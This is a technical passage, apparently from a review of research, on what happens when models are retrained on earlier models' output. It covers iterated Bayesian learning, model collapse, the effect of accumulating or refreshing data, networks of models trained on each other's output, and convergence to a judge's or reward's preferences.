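A short calculation gives the same 27%. The weak prior has the same effect as having already seen 3 sentences, and the strong prior the same effect as having seen 11. After ten real sentences, the prior makes up 3/13 of a weakly biased learner's estimate, or 0.23, and 11/21 of a strongly biased learner's, or 0.52. The long-run share is the average of the two expectations, weighted by these fractions:

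(0.23 × 0.67 + 0.52 × 0.09) / (0.23 + 0.52) = 0.27

The learners that change least in response to data therefore influence the chain most. In the mixed chain, the weakly biased learners produced rule-following sentences 36% of the time, compared with their own expectation of 67%. The strongly biased learners rose from 9% to 17.5%.

The weights also depend on the amount of data, so the bottleneck affects the limit even though every learner samples. With a single sentence per generation, the long-run share would be 35%, close to the plain average of 38%. With very large amounts of data, the share would approach 21%.

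In another simulation, Navarro and colleagues gave 5% of learners an extreme preference for the rule and the other 95% no preference, yet almost 80% of sentences ended up following the rule. The size of this effect again depends on the bottleneck. With ten sentences per generation, the weighted average above gives only 61% for this population, and it takes about 100 sentences per generation to reach 78%.

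When the same population took best guesses instead of sampling, nearly every sentence followed the rule by the hundredth generation. A best-guess learner with no preference copies the share of rule-following sentences it sees, so nothing it does tends to move that share back towards the middle. Only the 5% of learners with a preference shift the share steadily. Once every sentence follows the rule, neither kind of learner changes anything.

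Differences in how far learners trust their data have a similar effect. In one of the paper's examples, twelve jurors vote in turn, and each can see the previous juror's vote. Some jurors ignore it and vote for the plaintiff 40% of the time. Others lean 60% towards the plaintiff but treat the previous vote as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time. Because all the jurors heard the same trial, these trusting jurors count its evidence twice. A long line of them votes for the plaintiff 67% of the time, compared with 60% if each voted alone. When half the jury is trusting and half ignores the previous vote, the rate is much closer to 40%.

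These simulations are relevant to AI because developers start from different pretrained models and may train on one another's output. If their models behave like these learners, the shared text will drift towards the tendencies of the models that further training changes least. Those models may not be the most common or the most accurate. The simulations did not include anyone judging or filtering the sentences, which could change this result.

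### Learners with several teachers

A language model learns from text by many writers, and a web corpus may contain the output of many different models. In Smith (2009), *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, each learner receives utterances from several members of the previous generation but must settle on one of two grammars. Although all learners share the same prior and sample from their posteriors, the population no longer converges to the prior, and one grammar takes over almost completely.

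The table shows the long-run share held by the grammar that the prior favours when both grammars start with equal shares and 5% of utterances contain an error. Each utterance comes from a separately chosen teacher.

| Prior probability of the favoured grammar | 1 utterance | 2 utterances | 3 utterances | 5 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.548 | 0.978 | 0.997 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.822 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
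| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

With one utterance there is only one teacher, and the share equals the prior. With three or more utterances, a prior of 0.51 gives nearly the same result as a prior of 0.90. More data exaggerate the preference here, whereas less data exaggerated it among the best-guess learners of Dowman and colleagues.

This happens because each learner assumes that a single grammar produced everything it saw. If two utterances fit one grammar and one fits the other, the learner treats the third as an error. With errors at 5%, the data favour the majority grammar by 19 to 1, although only twice as many utterances fit it. Learners therefore adopt the more common grammar more often than it appears in the data, and its lead grows in each generation.

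The starting shares now also affect which grammar wins, unlike in an ergodic chain with one teacher per learner. With a prior of 0.6 and three utterances, the favoured grammar wins if it starts with more than about 45% of the population. Below that, the other grammar takes over, despite its lower prior probability.

Smith suggests that the original theorem might hold again if learners realise that their data may come from different speakers. It does if learners can hold several languages at once and expect strongly enough that several are in use. Language models are probably closer to this case than to Smith's, because one network can write both British and American spelling without treating either as an error.

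### Training sets that grow

With a fixed amount of data per generation, each learner has some small, constant chance of losing the first model's hypothesis, and over enough generations the loss becomes almost certain. Chazelle and Wang worked out how fast the training sets must grow to prevent this. Suppose the seed comes from one of *n* hypotheses, and the prior probability of that hypothesis is *p*. Each later learner will still hold it with probability at least 1 − ε if learner number *t* receives

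*m*ₜ = (4/*D*²) × ln(*n* × *t* / (ε × *p*))

examples. *D* measures how different the seed hypothesis's data are from those of its nearest rival, and runs from 0 for identical data to 1 for data that never overlap.

The chance that a learner switches hypothesis falls exponentially as the number of examples rises. If that number grows with the logarithm of *t*, the chance of a switch in generation *t* can shrink like 1/*t*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total risk over infinitely many generations stays finite. A large enough first training set makes that risk as small as we like.

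In the date example with 10% errors, *D*² is 0.64. To preserve a month-first seed with 95% probability, the formula requires 34 dates in the first generation and 77 in the thousandth. Each tenfold increase in the number of generations adds about 14 dates to the requirement. Because real chains are finite, the number of dates need not keep growing, and a fixed 77 per generation would be enough for a thousand generations.

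The amount of data must grow much faster if the hypotheses form a continuum. In the bell-curve model, every estimate moves slightly towards the prior mean, and more data make the move smaller. If the amount of data grew in proportion to the generation number, the moves would shrink in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these moves has no upper limit, so the seed's influence would fade to nothing. Chazelle and Wang prove that growth slightly faster than proportional is enough to preserve some of that influence.

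The next table compares the two cases. For the estimated mean, the seed starts one unit from the prior mean and may drift by at most 0.1 on average. A single observation has the same variance as the prior, and the amount of data grows in proportion to the generation number raised to the power 1.5.

| Generation | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates needed to preserve a month-first seed | 34 | 48 | 62 | 77 |
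| Observations needed to preserve an estimated mean | 30 | 949 | 30,000 | about 950,000 |

These amounts are sufficient, though not always necessary. The contrast suggests that a chain needs little data to preserve a clear either-or convention, but much more to preserve a matter of degree, such as how formal a text sounds.

Learners need fewer observations if they can learn from older sources. When each learner picks its teacher at random from all earlier generations, including the original source, the number of observations needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the generation number. Some learners then receive data from very early in the chain, before much drift has accumulated.

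Growing data can preserve part of a seed and still lose its variety. If the seed is a mixture of hypotheses, Chazelle and Wang guarantee only that most of the probability stays on those hypotheses as a group, not that each one keeps its original weight. In their model, a learner picks one hypothesis and draws all its examples from it. A seed that writes 70% of dates day first and 30% month first is therefore followed by a model that writes only one format, apart from errors, and larger training sets then preserve that format.

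### Inputs that come from the world

In all these chains, nothing from the outside world enters after the seed. But people usually talk about things around them, and language models usually answer prompts that someone else wrote. Perfors and Navarro (2014), in *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world*, showed that such inputs can affect what a chain converges to, even when every word comes from an earlier learner.

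Griffiths and Kalish had assumed that a language carries no expectations about which events will occur. A learner who sees an event but hears no description of it then has no reason to change its beliefs about the language. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, an earlier version of the work, drop this assumption. If some languages fit some kinds of events better, the events alone are evidence about the language. The long-run probability of a language *h* is then approximately

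Σₓ P(*h* | *x*) × Q(*x*)

where Q(*x*) is the probability that the world presents the events *x*, and P(*h* | *x*) is the learner's belief in *h* after seeing only those events. If learners see no events, this reduces to the prior.

In the date example, suppose each model receives one document from the world along with the date that its predecessor put on it. The models assume that 70% of documents are American if dates are month first and 30% if they are day first, but the actual share is 90%. An American document alone lowers the probability of day first from 0.8 to 0.63, and any other document raises it to 0.90. The formula gives a long-run share of 0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.66 for day first, instead of 0.80.

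The exact value for this chain is 0.67. The formula is approximate because it assumes the events each learner sees are representative of the world, which one document cannot be. With ten documents per generation, the formula gives about 0.02, so the inputs almost completely override the prior. No document came with a correct date, and nobody judged the dates.

To test the idea, Perfors and Navarro had people learn made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. The first person in each chain learned 36 random words, and each later person learned from the words the previous person had typed. The researchers ran two chains of 20 people with each of three sets of squares. One set had a gap between small and large squares, another had a gap between dark and light ones, and the third varied evenly.

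When the squares had a gap in size, the final words mostly separated small squares from large ones, and when the gap was in shade, they mostly separated dark from light. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the final words scored about 0.70 against the division that fitted the gap and below 0.10 against the other. When the squares varied evenly, both scores were close to 0.

Each set had only two chains, and the researchers call the results somewhat preliminary. The experiment also does not test the formula, because the squares with a gap may have been easier to group that way. But the participants presumably brought similar biases to all three sets, so the difference in the final words most likely came from the squares. Changing only the prompts in a training loop may likewise change where the loop ends, provided the model being trained learns from the prompts as well as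 the answers.

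## Retraining on unfiltered output: drift and model collapse

Most of the Bayesian learners described so far had a prior that kept pulling them back towards certain hypotheses. Other learners have almost no prior and fit their data as closely as they can. When such a learner trains only on its predecessor's unfiltered output, sampling errors from each round carry over to the next, and nothing corrects them.

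*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses rare items. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually covers a much narrower range. The paper traces collapse to three kinds of error. Sampling error occurs because each model is trained on a finite amount of data, and it is enough to cause collapse on its own. The other two occur when the model cannot represent the data exactly or when training fails to find the best fit.

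### Rare items disappear first

Suppose a model learns how often each surname appears in a list of a million names, then writes a million names to train the next model. A surname that appears once in the first list has a 37% chance of being absent from the second. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. The table shows the chance that a surname has vanished, depending on how often it appeared in the first list.

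| Appearances in the first list | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 14% |

If the chain runs long enough, only one surname remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each item's chance of being the last one left equals its original share. A surname with 1% of the first list is therefore the only one left in about one chain in 100, even though no learner preferred it.

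Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this end state is extremely remote. They estimate that the expected wait is proportional to the size of the training set times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. The formula works for two surnames but overstates the wait when there are many. All the names in a list of a million can be traced back to a single entry about two million rounds earlier, on average, however many surnames the first list contained.

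Either way, complete collapse would take an extremely long time with training sets of trillions of words. But the rarest items start to disappear in the first round, so Schaeffer and colleagues' further conclusion, that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the *onset* of collapse, doesn't follow.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose a model draws *n* numbers from a bell curve, and the next model fits a new bell curve to them by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the mean and variance that make the numbers most probable. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average too small by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. After *k* rounds, the expected variance is

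original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ

With *n* = 100 and *k* = 100, an average of about 37% remains. A few unusually wide chains raise this average, and a typical chain retains only about 13%.

Meanwhile, the mean wanders. Each round moves it by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by *n*. Adding up these moves gives an expected squared distance from the original mean of

original variance × [1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ]

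which is exactly the variance that the curve has lost. If many chains start from the same data on people's heights, one may end up writing only heights near 165 cm and another only heights near 178 cm. Pooled together, the output of all the chains would still be as varied as the original data.

Shumailov and colleagues proved collapse for a learner that estimates the variance by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The variance of any single chain still shrinks to zero with probability one, but the expected variance stays constant because a tiny fraction of chains have very large variances. The expected squared distance between the fitted mean and the original mean grows without limit, increasing by the original variance divided by *n* in each round.

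### How a prior turns drift into convergence

Now give the learner a prior. Suppose it knows the variance σ² of the individual numbers and has a bell-shaped prior with variance τ² for their mean. In these symbols, the convergence rate that Griffiths and colleagues derived for such learners is

*w* = *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + σ²)

The half-life in the table is the number of rounds it takes for the start's influence to fall by half, with σ = 1.

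| Prior's standard deviation τ | Numbers per round *n* | *w* | Half-life in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 | 69 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9989 | 624 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.99999 | about 62,000 |

If the learners sample from their posteriors, the means of many chains end up distributed like the prior. Each round adds a random step with variance τ²(1 − *w*²). As the prior gets flatter, *w* approaches 1 and the variance of the step approaches 2σ²/*n*, half from the finite data and half from sampling the posterior. In this limit, the chain becomes a random walk, which has no stationary distribution.

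So drift and convergence to the prior are the same process seen over different lengths of time. With τ = 100, the chain eventually converges to its prior, but over the first hundred rounds it is practically indistinguishable from a chain with no prior. A prior over the variance would similarly stop a sampling learner's distribution from narrowing to a point.

### Replacing, accumulating and refreshing data

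In these examples, each model's output replaces all the earlier data. Developers can also keep old data or add new real data, and this choice affects the size of the error and what the chain converges to.

In the simplest case, a learner estimates the mean of a distribution with known variance σ² by averaging its data. The first model trains on *n* real observations and has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*. The table gives the errors of later models as multiples of that amount.

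| What each later model trains on | Round 10 | Round 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same amount each round | 10 | 100 | none |
| Latest output only, amount proportional to the round number | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| Original real data and an equal amount of the latest output | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Original real data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |
| 10% fresh real data and 90% latest output, same total each round | 4.62 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
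| The same 10/90 batches, but with all earlier batches kept | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0 |

When new output replaces old data, each round adds one unit of error. When data accumulate, the batch added in round *k* makes up 1/*k* of the data, so its sampling error is divided by *k* and its squared error by *k*². The squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. In the second row, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit.

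Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved the π²/6 bound for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. With *d* inputs, *T* examples per round and noise of variance σ², the test error after *k* rounds is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) multiplied by *k* if each round's data replace the previous data, or by 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*k*² if the data accumulate. Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the bound to a wide family of statistical models in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, provided the datasets are large and estimates from real data centre on the true values.

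A chain can have bounded error without recovering the truth. If the original data were unrepresentative, a chain that only accumulates its own output preserves that mistake in its long-run average. A chain with 10% fresh data multiplies the mistake by 0.9 each round, so 35% of it remains after ten rounds. The fresh data are a training signal, and they determine this chain's long-run average. However, its individual models are less accurate than those in the accumulating chain because it discards real data after using them.

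Only the setup in the last row recovers the exact mean, because its amount of real data grows without limit. Recovery is slow, though. After 100 rounds, about 66% of the first dataset's influence remains, since 90% of each new batch repeats what earlier models learned. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) gives convergence guarantees for training on such mixtures in more general settings.

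Accumulation also preserves variety. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a formula by Kazdan and colleagues for bell curves fitted to all data so far. The expected variance converges to sin(*x*)/*x* times the original, where *x* = π/√*n* and *n* is the number of observations per round. With 100 observations per round, 98.4% of the original variance remains. For maximum likelihood with 10% fresh data and the same total each round, the share is about 95%.

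Bertrand and colleagues (2023) studied chains that keep mixing in real data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error stays bounded if the share of real data never falls below some positive level, the first model is good enough, and each model starts from its predecessor's weights. They stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The accumulating chain breaks the first condition, because its share of real data falls towards zero, but its error still stays bounded.

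### Early experiments and what the bounds leave out

The 2024 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since their largest language models had only 125 million parameters. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of new models on children's stories, with stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the original "real" data. Test error rose in every setting when they replaced the earlier data with model output, and stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a language model on its predecessor's continuations of Wikipedia text and found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

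Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image models on photographs of faces, and the error still rose slowly as data accumulated. The models continued to vary major features such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses.

One possible reason is systematic error, which the π²/6 bound doesn't cover. Suppose every fit is off by the same small amount *b* in the same direction. After 100 rounds, the error is 100*b* if data are replaced. If data accumulate, the error is *b*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 5.2*b*, and keeps growing slowly. With 10% fresh data, it settles at 10*b*, whether or not the developer keeps the old batches. Fresh data therefore limit a systematic error but don't remove it. Such an error is part of the learner's prior in the broad sense, so the long-run outcome depends on both the prior and the training signal.

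*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The analysis assumes a fixed share of fresh real data in every round. Truncation, one of the paper's four error sources, is enough on its own to make the models drift progressively away from the real data.

Accumulation can also fail abruptly. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, constructed families of distributions for which maximum likelihood works well on real data but has a constant chance of failing as soon as the developer adds an equal amount of synthetic data. The families include distributions with a very tall, narrow spike. Putting the spike on one data point makes that point extremely probable, so the second fit can contain such a spike even though the true distribution has none. The example is artificial, but it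 rules out a guarantee that covers every possible model.

In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) looked directly for the end point of such chains by training each new diffusion model from scratch on its predecessor's images. With class labels, chains started on handwritten digits continued to produce recognisable digits, but these became increasingly repetitive. Chains started on a more varied set of photographs lost most of their recognisable objects within five rounds and ended in simple textures or blobs of colour. The distance between successive generations levelled off in both cases, and the researchers interpret the chains as ergodic. A plateau is weak evidence for that, because a chain stuck in an absorbing state would also stop changing. Stronger evidence would come from chains that start from different images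 and end up alike.

### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern average error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. Four concern the model's outputs: their variance vanishes, rare items disappear, categories are lost or blurred, or things appear that never occur in real data. The eighth defines collapse as a change in how much additional data improves a model.

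Whether a bell curve collapses under the definition based on unlimited error depends on how the learner estimates the variance. If the learner divides by *n* − 1, the expected squared distance from the original curve grows without limit, so the chain collapses. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the wandering mean, not the vanishing variance. If the learner divides by *n*, the expected squared distance never exceeds twice the original variance, so the chain does not collapse under this definition, even though every chain shrinks to a single point in both cases.

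The same ambiguity led researchers to disagree about a single graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a chain of image models whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted the increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

The π²/6 result differs in a similar way from the claim by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the data becomes negligible. Suppose 10% of a training set comes from an older model whose mean is off by 0.5. The new estimate will be off by about 0.05. This error is bounded, but adding more data in the same proportions won't reduce it. Developers who want to avoid disaster may accept that, but those who expect steady improvement from larger datasets won't.

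*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging a chain by the probability that it ends far from the truth, because developers run one chain and never see an average over many. This is a good reason to distrust expected values here. With the corrected variance, the average variety across all possible chains does not fall, although each chain eventually loses all its variety.

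For models pretrained on web data, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error, because real data accumulate and developers keep improving their filters. They expect models to lose some rare material but consider it unclear how much or how quickly. The bounds only partly support this forecast, because they cover average error in simple models, and a model can lose many rare items with little effect on its average error.

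### When the retained samples are biased

The accumulation results assume that the samples fairly represent the model's output. Qiao and colleagues analysed what happens when a developer keeps only the samples closest to some target, for example when a hospital checks synthetic patient records against its own unrepresentative patients. Even if all earlier data remain in the training set, the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero.

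The variance falls as a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the target is the current mean and the developer keeps the closest half of the samples, those samples have 14% of the model's variance. With very large batches, the accumulated data then retain about 14% of the original variance after 10 rounds, 2% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. If each selected batch replaced the earlier data, less than a millionth would remain after 10 rounds.

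Low-temperature sampling also over-represents common outputs, even if nobody inspects them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that test error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0 when they replaced earlier data instead of accumulating it. Accumulating data prevented the rise at both temperatures, but they did not test fully deterministic output. Selection can improve a chain if the judge selects for correctness.

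### Models trained on one another's output

On the web, a model's training data may include text from many other models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats these models as a network through which information flows. Across a wide range of settings, a model collapses if information reaches it, directly or through other models, from a model that receives no information from a stable data source. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can remain stable if its teacher is anchored to real data, so collapse depends on where the synthetic data ultimately come from, not just on their share.

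Stable models can still grow more alike. Suppose two developers estimate the same quantity, but one's real data averages 0 and the other's averages 1. In every round, each developer trains its model half on its own real data and half on the pooled output of both models. Apart from sampling noise, the models settle at 0.25 and 0.75. If 90% of the training data came from the shared pool, they would settle at 0.45 and 0.55.

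This convergence can be useful. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied developers who share some public data and also hold private data. Information from the private data spread through the models' published output, so a model could learn things missing from its own training set. In their linear theory, repeated exchange can remove a bias that a developer's own data could never correct. The exchange also makes the models more similar, and they found both effects in experiments with language models.

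In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) derive a stability condition for networks in which every model also has access to real data. For each model, they calculate how strongly retraining amplifies a small change in the models that supply its synthetic data, then multiply this factor by the share of that data each supplier provides. A fixed point is stable against small disturbances if every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix has an absolute value below 1. In the averaging example, a model that uses λ units of synthetic data per unit of real data has an amplification factor of λ/(1 + λ), which is always below 1. The factor can exceed 1 for more complex models, and loops of models that train on one another's output can then keep magnifying a disturbance.

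The condition guarantees stability near a fixed point, but that point need not match anyone's real data. When developers have different real data, their models generally settle away from the values they would have reached alone, as the two developers' models did at 0.25 and 0.75. Access to real data also affects how much influence each developer has. If the developer with an average of 0 uses 90% real data and the other still uses 50%, their models settle at about 0.04 and 0.68, and the shared text averages 0.36 instead of 0.5. The model that changes least has the greater effect on the shared text, as the most strongly biased learners did in the chains of Navarro and colleagues.

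## Retraining with a judge or reward: convergence to the training signal

Errors build up when models retrain on unfiltered output, but a judge that filters every batch can correct them. Because the judge acts in every generation, its influence accumulates while the first model's influence fades. In the simplest cases, the models converge to whatever the judge favours, even if the first model was far from it.

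### A judge with its own belief

Yi and colleagues analysed this process for linear regression, with *x* for the inputs and *y* for the number to be predicted. The judge has its own belief about the correct weights for the inputs, θ_c, and accepts a data point if

|*y* − *x*·θ_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ_c

The left side is the distance between the data point and the judge's prediction. On the right side, *r* sets how much the two may differ, and σ_c allows for noise. In each round, the current model generates values of *y* for chosen inputs, the judge discards some of them, and the next model fits its weights to the rest by least squares.

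The researchers chose the inputs so that each weight could be estimated separately, which reduces the problem to estimating an average. Suppose a model writes summaries whose lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 120 words and a standard deviation of 20. The judge's target average is 100 words, and it accepts any summary between 60 and 140. About 16% of the model's summaries are too long for the judge and only 0.1% are too short, so the accepted summaries average 114 words. A model trained on a large number of them will also average 114, and the next two models will average 111 and 108.

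This update is a *contraction*, meaning that each round multiplies the gap between the model and the judge by a factor below 1. When the model is near the judge's belief, this factor equals the variance of the accepted outputs divided by the variance of all outputs, which is always below 1 because filtering removes the extremes. The next table shows how the factor depends on the judge's strictness.

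| Judge accepts lengths within | Share accepted at the end | Factor per round | Rounds to reduce a small gap to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words of its belief | 68% | 0.29 | 4 |
| 40 words | 95% | 0.77 | 18 |
| 60 words | 99.7% | 0.97 | 171 |

All three chains end at 100 words, so strictness changes how fast they converge but not the limit. Yi and colleagues likewise found, in 60-round simulations with a biased judge, that the model converged to the judge's belief rather than the truth, and that it converged faster when the judge was stricter.

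For the model's outputs to settle, the judge must reject outputs on both sides of its belief. If it rejected only summaries longer than 120 words, the average length would keep falling, more and more slowly, without ever settling. An average of 100 words would fall by about 6 words in the next round, but an average of 60 would fall by only about 0.1.

### How much data the theorem requires

Yi and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives an upper limit on the expected squared distance between the model's weights after *k* rounds, θ_k, and the judge's belief:

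E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + *p*σ² Σⱼ ρ²⁽ᵏ⁻ʲ⁾⁻¹/*n*ⱼ

Here ρ is the contraction factor, *p* is the number of weights, σ² is the noise variance, and *n*ⱼ is the number of accepted data points per weight in round *j*. The sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1. The first term is what remains of the starting model, and it shrinks to zero. The second is the sampling error from every round so far, with older errors weighted less.

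The second term also vanishes if the number of accepted points never falls and grows without limit, however slowly. By contrast, Chazelle and Wang's guarantee for preserving an estimated mean without a judge required the data to grow faster than linearly with the generation number.

With a fixed amount of data per round, the model keeps fluctuating around the judge's belief. In the summary example with the 40-word rule, the typical gap is about 2.8 words with 100 accepted summaries per round and about 0.28 words with 10,000. Without the judge, the average length would drift without limit.

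### Why a slightly biased judge helps at first

A model trained on few real examples has some error due to chance. Each round of filtering shrinks this error but also moves the model towards the judge's mistakes. Yi and colleagues show that the first effect can dominate in early rounds and the second in later ones.

Suppose the true average length is 100 words and the first model learns from 100 real summaries, with a typical error of 2 words. The table shows the typical error in later rounds under the 40-word rule, with very large batches.

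| Error in the judge's belief | Round 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 word | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 words | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The first round reduces the error in every row, even when the judge is less accurate than the model it is judging. A developer who measured only that round would see little difference between a perfect judge and one that eventually makes the model worse. With very large batches, the model ends up better than it started only if the judge's error is smaller than the first model's typical error. Even with a perfect judge and unlimited data, retraining takes many rounds, because each round removes only part of the remaining error.

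### Strictness matters when the learner has a prior

In this model the limit doesn't depend on the judge's strictness, because least squares has no prior to pull the estimate away. Suppose instead that every learner has a prior of 140 words with a weight of 10%, and the accepted summaries get the other 90%. The chain then settles at about 105 words if the judge accepts lengths within 20 words of its belief, 112 if it accepts those within 40, and 125 if it accepts those within 60.

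If a lenient judge favors 100 words, the model therefore ends up closer to the learner's prior than to the judge's preference. Real learners have priors, so in practice a judge's strictness should affect where the model converges as well as how fast.

### Tests on images and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested their predictions on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images. The judge was a second network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the judge scored as most realistic, and trained the generator on those.

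They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images reached 17.56. Without a judge, quality deteriorated severely. The generator in the filtered chain had trained on only 500 real images, so any further information about real digits had to come from the judge's choices. Judges trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest judges, quality stopped improving early or got worse.

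A second measure, based on how probable the generator makes real images, followed the predicted rise and fall more closely. It improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. By round 50 it was about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real data (lower is again better). The researchers tried adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images to the batch each round. Chains with larger batches improved faster at first, but all three ended near the same value, which fits the claim that the judge determines the limit. FID kept improving in the later rounds while the second measure worsened. FID better reflects realism, which the judge was selecting for.

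In a test on news summaries, a 135-million-parameter language model summarized the articles in its training set. The judge kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, and the model trained on these. Over 15 rounds, scores on new articles rose and then levelled off, while the scores of a model retrained without filtering fluctuated around their starting value. This judge had access to the human summaries, so the experiment doesn't test what a biased judge would do. The theorem also doesn't cover the selection rule used in both experiments, which kept a fixed share of the best outputs instead of everything within a fixed distance of a belief.

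### Rewards multiply the odds

A judge can also give each output *x* a score, or reward, *r*(*x*). In a common form of reward training, developers look for the distribution *p* that maximises

average reward − β × D(*p*, *q*)

where *q* is an earlier model that serves as the *anchor*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the anchor's, and β sets how heavily the developer penalises this movement.

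At the best *p*, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total. This means that *r*(*x*) − β ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) must be the same for every output, which gives

*p*(*x*) ∝ *q*(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

If the anchor in each round is the previous model, these factors multiply. After *n* rounds,

*p*ₙ(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) · exp(*n* · *r*(*x*)/β)

Suppose a question has two answers, and the first model gives the worse one 99% of the time. The better answer's reward is higher by exactly β, so each round multiplies its odds by *e* (about 2.72). The table shows the better answer's probability with a *moving anchor* (always the previous model) and with a *fixed anchor* (always the starting model).

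| Round | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving anchor | 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% | 92% | 99.6% |
| Fixed anchor | 1% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

With a fixed anchor, every round solves the same problem and gives the same answer. *The Frontier Must Grow* uses a fixed anchor, with a penalty that holds the model near its original base model. A fixed anchor can still allow a large change, because one round with a fixed anchor and a β ten times smaller has the same effect as ten rounds with a moving anchor. The size of the change depends on the total reward pressure applied relative to the starting model.

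### When users choose the training data

A moving anchor can arise without anyone designing one. Image generators such as Midjourney show a user four pictures for one prompt, the user picks a favourite, and the favourites can become training data for later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this process mathematically. It assumes that a user picks one of *K* candidates, each with probability proportional to exp(*r*), where *r* is the candidate's reward, and that the next model learns the distribution of the chosen outputs exactly.

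When users choose among very many candidates, retraining on their choices gives the reward formula with β = 1 and the previous model as the anchor, although nobody computes a reward or a penalty. The candidates come from the previous model, so its probabilities carry over into the training data, where users' choices scale them up or down. After *t* rounds, the result matches reward training from the first model with β = 1/*t*.

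Fewer candidates slow this down. The next table uses the same two answers, with a reward difference of 1.

| Candidates per choice | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 34% |
| 4 | 21% | 92% |
| Very many | 60% | 99.6% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(*r*) rises each round by an amount at least proportional to the variance of exp(*r*). Improvement is therefore fastest when the model's outputs vary widely in reward, and stops once they all earn the same reward. In the limit, only outputs with the highest reward remain.

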